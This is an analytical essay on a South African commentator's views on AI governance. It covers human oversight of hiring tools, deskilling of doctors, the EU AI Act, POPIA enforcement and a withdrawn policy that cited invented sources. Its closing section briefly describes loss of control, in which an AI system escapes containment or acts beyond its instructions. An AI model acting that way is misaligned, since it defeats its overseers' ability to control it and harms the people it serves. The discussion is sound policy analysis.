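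Participants in an experiment have less at stake than recruiters, but professionals also struggled. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed it in 55% of cases and were no less likely to do so when the AI was biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Yet the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The Act does at least mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

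Kaya and Bogers got a more encouraging result from records of 58,765 vacancies on the job portal Jobindex. The portal's software recommends candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can use or skip the list, then search the database themselves. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
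|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped its list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used its list and then searched | 0.85 |
| Their picks from the list only | 0.79 |
| Their picks from the later search only | 0.88 |

Recruiters corrected some of the software's bias when they picked from its list, but the result was still slightly less equal than when they ignored the software. The improvement came from the candidates they found afterwards. The researchers think that seeing the list first somehow helped the search. Another explanation is that the vacancies differed, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard the job seemed. The ratio also doesn't adjust for qualifications, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

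Even so, the Danish recruiters could look beyond the shortlist, which a person who only approves or rejects one cannot do. They also chose more equally the more closely they examined candidates. A recruiter with 18 seconds per applicant can formally overrule the tool but has little chance to do so well. An employer that wants oversight to work should therefore give recruiters the whole pool of applicants and enough time to search it.

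### Whether people lose the skill

Steyn lists "the erosion of human judgement" among the hidden costs of dependency. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. The 19 experienced doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before they had the AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

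The AI may not have caused the whole fall. The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers adjusted only for the differences they had measured. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had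 the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once adjusted for differences between patients, it was about the same as before they used AI.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The trial was also too small to rule out a drop of about five points among experienced doctors.

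Steyn's worry is closer to the Polish situation, in which people use AI every day and then have to manage without it. But spotting a polyp is a quick visual task, and a recruiter's or director's judgement may be affected differently. As a simple precaution, employers could have recruiters assess some applications each month before seeing the tool's ranking. Recruiters would stay in practice, and employers would learn whether their recruiters' judgement was getting worse.

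### Who can stop the system

Steyn asks what happens when a system that a company depends on "fails, degrades or is miscalibrated". He doesn't say who may then switch it off, on what evidence, or how fast.

Others go further on who should have the power to stop an AI system. AB magazine's *AI buck stops with boards* argues that someone senior needs the authority to use the kill switch. Under South Africa's King V code of 2025, boards should oversee technology, according to ENS's *From AI policy to AI governance*. But a board that meets every few months can't stop a tool at short notice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a designated person be able to question and override a high-risk system, as the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) explains. For certain police systems, the Commission's guidelines say that overseers need competence,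 training, authority and clear procedures, and should stop a system that doesn't perform as intended. Employers could apply the same rule to their own systems.

Naming a person to oversee an AI system isn't enough. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, the legal scholar Johann Laux described an overseer who receives two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. The company can then tick a box, but it won't know whether the instructions work unless it tests her. She may also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when the technology fails. Laux said that ISO was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it.

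Waiting for stronger evidence that a recruitment tool is biased delays action. Suppose that 200 men and 200 equally qualified women apply each week, and that the tool shortlists 50 of the men and 36 of the women. Women are then 72% as likely as men to be shortlisted, below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. After one week, a gap of that size could be luck. After four weeks at the same rates, luck is very unlikely, but by then the tool has shortlisted 56 fewer women than men. A sensible rule would let the head of recruitment suspend the tool within a day on the weaker evidence, and let the review board decide whether to drop it once the stronger evidence is available.

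A company can suspend the tool only if its recruiters can take over the next morning. If it has kept one recruiter out of five and given her two hours for 400 applications, it may be unable to use its kill switch in practice.

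## The laws he favours and how they compare with international debates

Steyn wants laws that would oblige companies to follow some of his advice, which they are otherwise free to ignore. His model is the EU AI Act. In December 2023, a week after EU negotiators agreed on the Act's main terms, he recommended it in *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act can be a blueprint* as a pattern for African technology policy. Steyn and colleagues used the word "blueprint" again the following April.

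According to the law firm Matheson (2026), the Act's purposes include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI", which is nearly Steyn's own phrase and helps explain the law's appeal to him. He described it as aimed mainly at the private sector, but its high-risk list also covers uses by police, border and welfare authorities, which should matter to him given his worries about state surveillance. Steyn noted that the Act exempts military and defence uses. It also exempts national security, so an exact copy would not restrain South Africa's intelligence services.

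### How the Act works

The Act's risk categories depend on what people use AI for, so the same software is high-risk when it sorts job applications but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

| Category | Example | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Screening CVs, scoring credit | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
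| High risk, inside regulated products | A safety component in a lift | Much the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing new | None |

Foreign companies have to comply with the Act if they sell an AI system in the EU or if people there use its output. ITWeb gives the example of a South African company whose chatbot serves European customers. That company may need to do little more than tell customers they are talking to a machine. A Cape Town firm that sells a CV-screening tool to a Dutch employer would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, but the Act wouldn't apply if it sold the same tool to an employer in Durban.

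Malinga (2025) reported in *National AI policy lacks consequences for transgressors* that fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. A small software firm with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000 for neglecting its high-risk duties, which might still wipe out a year's profit.

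### Whether his statements fit together

In August 2024, as the EU's AI Act took effect, Business Day ran a column by Steyn under the headline that the Act "could have dire consequences" for South African companies. Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not be his. Steyn (2024) linked to the column from podcast notes that describe the Act as "a crucial piece of law". The two descriptions are compatible, because the Act could be a good model for South Africa's own rules and still be expensive for South African exporters who have to comply with it.

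He had never proposed copying the Act exactly. In a July 2024 interview, ITWeb's *AI regulation poses many challenges*, he hoped that South Africa would follow the Act's principles but "flavour" them from an African point of view. He also wanted legislators to take their time and include everyone. "If you're a dictator, you can probably have an AI Act tomorrow," he said. He didn't say which parts of the Act he would change.

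His remarks in March 2025 are harder to reconcile. Chairing a panel at an ITWeb conference, he called the Act "safe and sensible", then said that if South Africa wanted to be aggressive, "the US approach is the one to follow", because it also drives innovation. He said he had read that the law was slowing European innovation, but didn't know whether this was correct. At that point, only the bans and a duty to train staff had taken effect, seven weeks earlier. Fear of future costs might have put off some investors, but a fellow panellist, Rejoice Malisa-van der Walt, also pointed to older problems, including scarce investment and bankruptcy rules that make it hard to start again.

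The US had no general AI law, so the American approach mostly meant relying on existing laws, some of which are strict. American lenders have had to give refused borrowers specific reasons since the 1970s, whether or not a computer made the decision, so Steyn's loan applicant would get an explanation under either the European or the American system. The choice he presents between safety and innovation is therefore too simple for the loan case, the one he cares about most. He seems to favour the European principles but to be unsure of their drawbacks.

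### What Europe's delay means for a blueprint

Steyn expected the EU to need two years to adopt the Act formally. Adoption took less than eight months, but applying the law has been much slower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies that assess loan applications gained 16 months, so their duties will begin almost four years after Steyn's "blueprint" column.

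AIhub's *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* (2025) attributes the proposal to intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. The trade site Forkast blames unprepared governments, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their AI authorities by June 2026. Both explanations could be right. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendment kept the Act's structure and risk-based approach and added new bans, so other countries can still copy the design. But they would also need inspectors, technical standards and money, which rich European countries struggled to have ready on time.

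### A good law, weakly enforced

Steyn's main doubt about an AI law is whether anyone would enforce it. At the 2025 panel he praised POPIA again but said, "I have not seen anyone go to prison for not following it." He added that there were probably 10,000 breaches nobody knew about, and that the government already wanted to put AI on top of that.

Prison sentences are a poor measure of how well POPIA works, because they are mainly for people who obstruct the Information Regulator or defy its orders. The Regulator normally investigates, orders an organisation to fix the problem, and can fine it up to R10 million if it doesn't. The figure of 10,000 is a guess.

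The Regulator's record still gives him some support. It issued its first fine in July 2023, 22 months after a ransomware attack on the Department of Justice in September 2021. The department was fined R5 million for not carrying out the Regulator's orders after the attack. In December 2024 the Regulator fined the Department of Basic Education the same amount in a dispute over publishing school-leavers' exam results. So POPIA does have consequences, but they come slowly. Fining a government department also just moves public money between offices, so it is unlikely to deter banks.

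The Legal Quorum reports that the Regulator has published no guidelines or codes of conduct for section 71, POPIA's rule on automated decisions, including those made by AI. A bank that wants to comply has to guess what the section requires, and so does a customer who wants to complain.

According to Juta, Tlakula, the Regulator's chair, wants POPIA to be the basis for AI regulation, with AI-specific rules added to it. Steyn's pessimism would be justified if the same office had to police both laws with the same staff. But Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) explains that the government had already chosen to divide the work among existing regulators. The authorities that license and supervise banks have more power over a lender than the Information Regulator does. Steyn's argument shows that a new law needs an enforcer with money and expertise, but it doesn't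 show that the country should do without such a law.

Others have drawn that conclusion more firmly. Bruce Bassett, the third member of the 2025 panel, said that South Africa's policy framework followed the EU Act "but without the teeth". *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis that argues for enforceable rules based on the constitution instead of voluntary principles.

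### The policy that cited invented research

Steyn told the 2025 panel that South Africa should have made some progress towards a national AI policy by July 2025. He expected the process to take a long time and the result not to be "too far away from the EU approach". The government published its draft policy on 10 April 2026.

He was largely right about the content. The drafters drew on the EU Act and principles from UNESCO and the OECD, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). They also added the kind of local element he had asked for: ubuntu, a southern African ethic that ties each person's humanity to other people's. Organisations would probably have had to make their AI systems auditable, explain the systems' decisions and let people override them. The draft also proposed an AI regulator, an ombudsperson to hear complaints,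 and an "insurance superfund" to compensate people for harm when liability was unclear.

South Africa's AI regulation may take a different legal form from Europe's. The law firm Michalsons says there will be no separate South African AI Act and compares the plan to use existing laws with the approach in Britain and Australia. However, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November 2026 members of Parliament were considering a dedicated Act.

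The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, after 16 days, because the news site News24 had found that at least six of its 67 citations were invented. Malatsi thought the most likely explanation was that nobody had checked them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). The department suspended two officials (Creamer, *Virtue of necessity*, 2026). The cabinet, which had approved the draft in March, approved its withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

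Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. In late November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new version. The process is slow, but it isn't yet the inclusive lawmaking Steyn had in mind.

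Steyn responded within weeks of the withdrawal in *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*, where he blamed the department's lack of a checking procedure more than the minister or the software. He says someone must independently verify every claim, citation and source in an AI-assisted document before it leaves the organisation. This is good advice, and it would have taken little time to follow. At ten minutes each, one person could have checked the 67 citations in about 11 hours.

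He also wanted the panel redrafting the policy to keep the superfund, the ombudsperson and the risk tiers, which he thought the scandal had "obscured rather than invalidated". The AI policy researcher Rachel Adams drew a similar distinction in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, writing that the policy's credibility might be in jeopardy but its legitimacy should not be in question. Both are right that a false footnote doesn't make a proposal bad. But the superfund has other problems. DLA Piper asks who would pay for it, who would count as affected and how to calculate compensation. For example, it is hard to say what a woman loses when a biased model refuses her a loan.

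Steyn thought the real harm of the delay was a "governance vacuum" that would hurt the poorest people. This is a little overstated. POPIA and the National Credit Act still apply, and the original timetable did not provide for full implementation before 2027/28, so most of the vacuum already existed, though the delay does prolong it.

### Two figures that fail his own rule

Steyn's verification rule would have caught two of his own mistakes from 2024. In February, according to Mzekandaba, he told a conference that South Africa ranked 196th on an AI-readiness index "compiled by the University of Oxford", and 12th in Africa. Both ranks can't be right, because 42 of Africa's 54 countries would then have to rank below South Africa. The index would need at least 238 countries, and the world has fewer than 200.

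He probably meant the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a consultancy separate from the University of Oxford. The 2023 edition covered 193 countries and placed South Africa in the upper half, which contradicts the suggestion that it was almost last in the world. The ranking doesn't refute his complaint that the country was nowhere on regulation, because the index measures how well governments are placed to use AI.

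That July he told ITWeb that training the model behind ChatGPT had used 1,078 kilowatt-hours of electricity and produced about 550 tonnes of carbon. That would be half a tonne of carbon per kilowatt-hour, when even a coal-fired power station emits only about a kilogram of carbon dioxide. He must have meant megawatt-hours. In 2021 the computer scientist David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's first model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted the equivalent of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Steyn therefore got the carbon about right but understated the electricity roughly a thousandfold, which weakened his argument that people talk too little about AI's environmental impact.

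### International principles and South African risks

Steyn's views are broadly consistent with the main international agreements. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 that call for fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. In his "blueprint" column, Steyn approved of the EU's decision to follow the OECD's definition of an AI system. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which its member states adopted unanimously, sets out similar principles and adds that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is stricter than Steyn's position, since he has encouraged the police to scan messages for signs of an uprising.

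Neither document is binding, and almost anyone can endorse principles this broad. Disagreements start when a government has to decide how much bias to allow or who should pay for an audit.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from July 2024, is closer to Steyn's question about the boy in Soweto. It also deals with risk but gives much more attention to what African countries lack, such as computing power, local data, skills and tools in African languages. A version of the EU Act could protect the boy from a biased school-admissions system, but it wouldn't give him a tutor in isiZulu.

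Ormond (2022), in *Exploring Ethics Risk in South Africa's Artificial Intelligence Industry*, shows more precisely where a European blueprint falls short. Emile Ormond took six common risks from research in wealthier countries: unclear accountability, bias, opaque systems, loss of human autonomy, social and economic harm, and malicious use. Ormond then interviewed 16 experts connected with South Africa's AI industry. They broadly recognised all six but raised five more, which Ormond summarised for The Conversation:

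- data and models imported from abroad
- a shortage of data that reflects local conditions
- worsening inequality
- a public and policymakers with only a crude understanding of AI
- the absence of policy and regulation

Ormond's list is still relevant, although sixteen people can't represent a whole industry and Ormond finished the thesis in the year ChatGPT appeared. The invented citations suggest that policymakers' understanding is still a problem, and the country still has no AI policy. Steyn has raised most of these concerns, including the reliance on foreign models, but the EU Act deals mainly with the first six. It can require representative data for a high-risk system, but it can't supply data that nobody has collected. An African "flavour" would therefore have to include public spending and education, neither of which Steyn mentions in his remarks on the Act.

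### Catastrophe and loss of control

Steyn says much less about the most serious risks in the international debate. When he wrote about catastrophe, in *Is AI on a path to economic catastrophe?* (2023), he meant financial ruin. He feared that AI could make financial systems too complex for anyone to understand. He had also warned of deliberate misuse in *Artificial intelligence has quickly infiltrated our everyday lives* (2021), whose subheading refers to "sinister purposes". In *Business leaders need to stay abreast with AI regulation* (April 2023), he noted that AI's rapid breakthroughs had led to calls for more restrictions and more cautious deployment.

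Loss of control is a different danger. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* describes it as a situation in which nobody can contain a system that is far more capable than people and pursues the goals it was given with "indifference to human welfare". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. Other researchers consider such numbers guesswork.

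At the 2025 panel, Bassett raised the subject of losing control of AI. He said that future models might have an IQ of 170 or even 200 and become national security risks, and that businesses should plan for the possibility that someone like Donald Trump would want the models switched off. Malinga's report includes no reply from Steyn. Steyn also doesn't discuss loss of control in the 2024 ITWeb interview or in his article on the withdrawn policy, so it is unclear whether he thinks the danger is remote or just outside his field.

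The EU Act, which Steyn recommends, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The chapter requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among these risks. Anyone who uses the Act as a blueprint has to decide whether to keep this chapter, and Steyn gives no guidance on this in his comments on adapting the law.

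Steyn comes closest to the subject when he writes about dependency. In 2025 the researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even though no machine rebels. Steyn describes much the same process inside a single company. He treats it as a management problem, though, and doesn't ask what would happen if every bank, ministry and newspaper went through it at once.

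South Africa's policymakers may have to go further than Steyn has. In a December 2026 interview with TechCentral, Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the panel on the new draft, discussed who is accountable when AI goes rogue. A South African law could do little about how American or Chinese companies train their models, but it could settle who pays when one of their systems, working for a South African bank, does something nobody at the bank told it to do.
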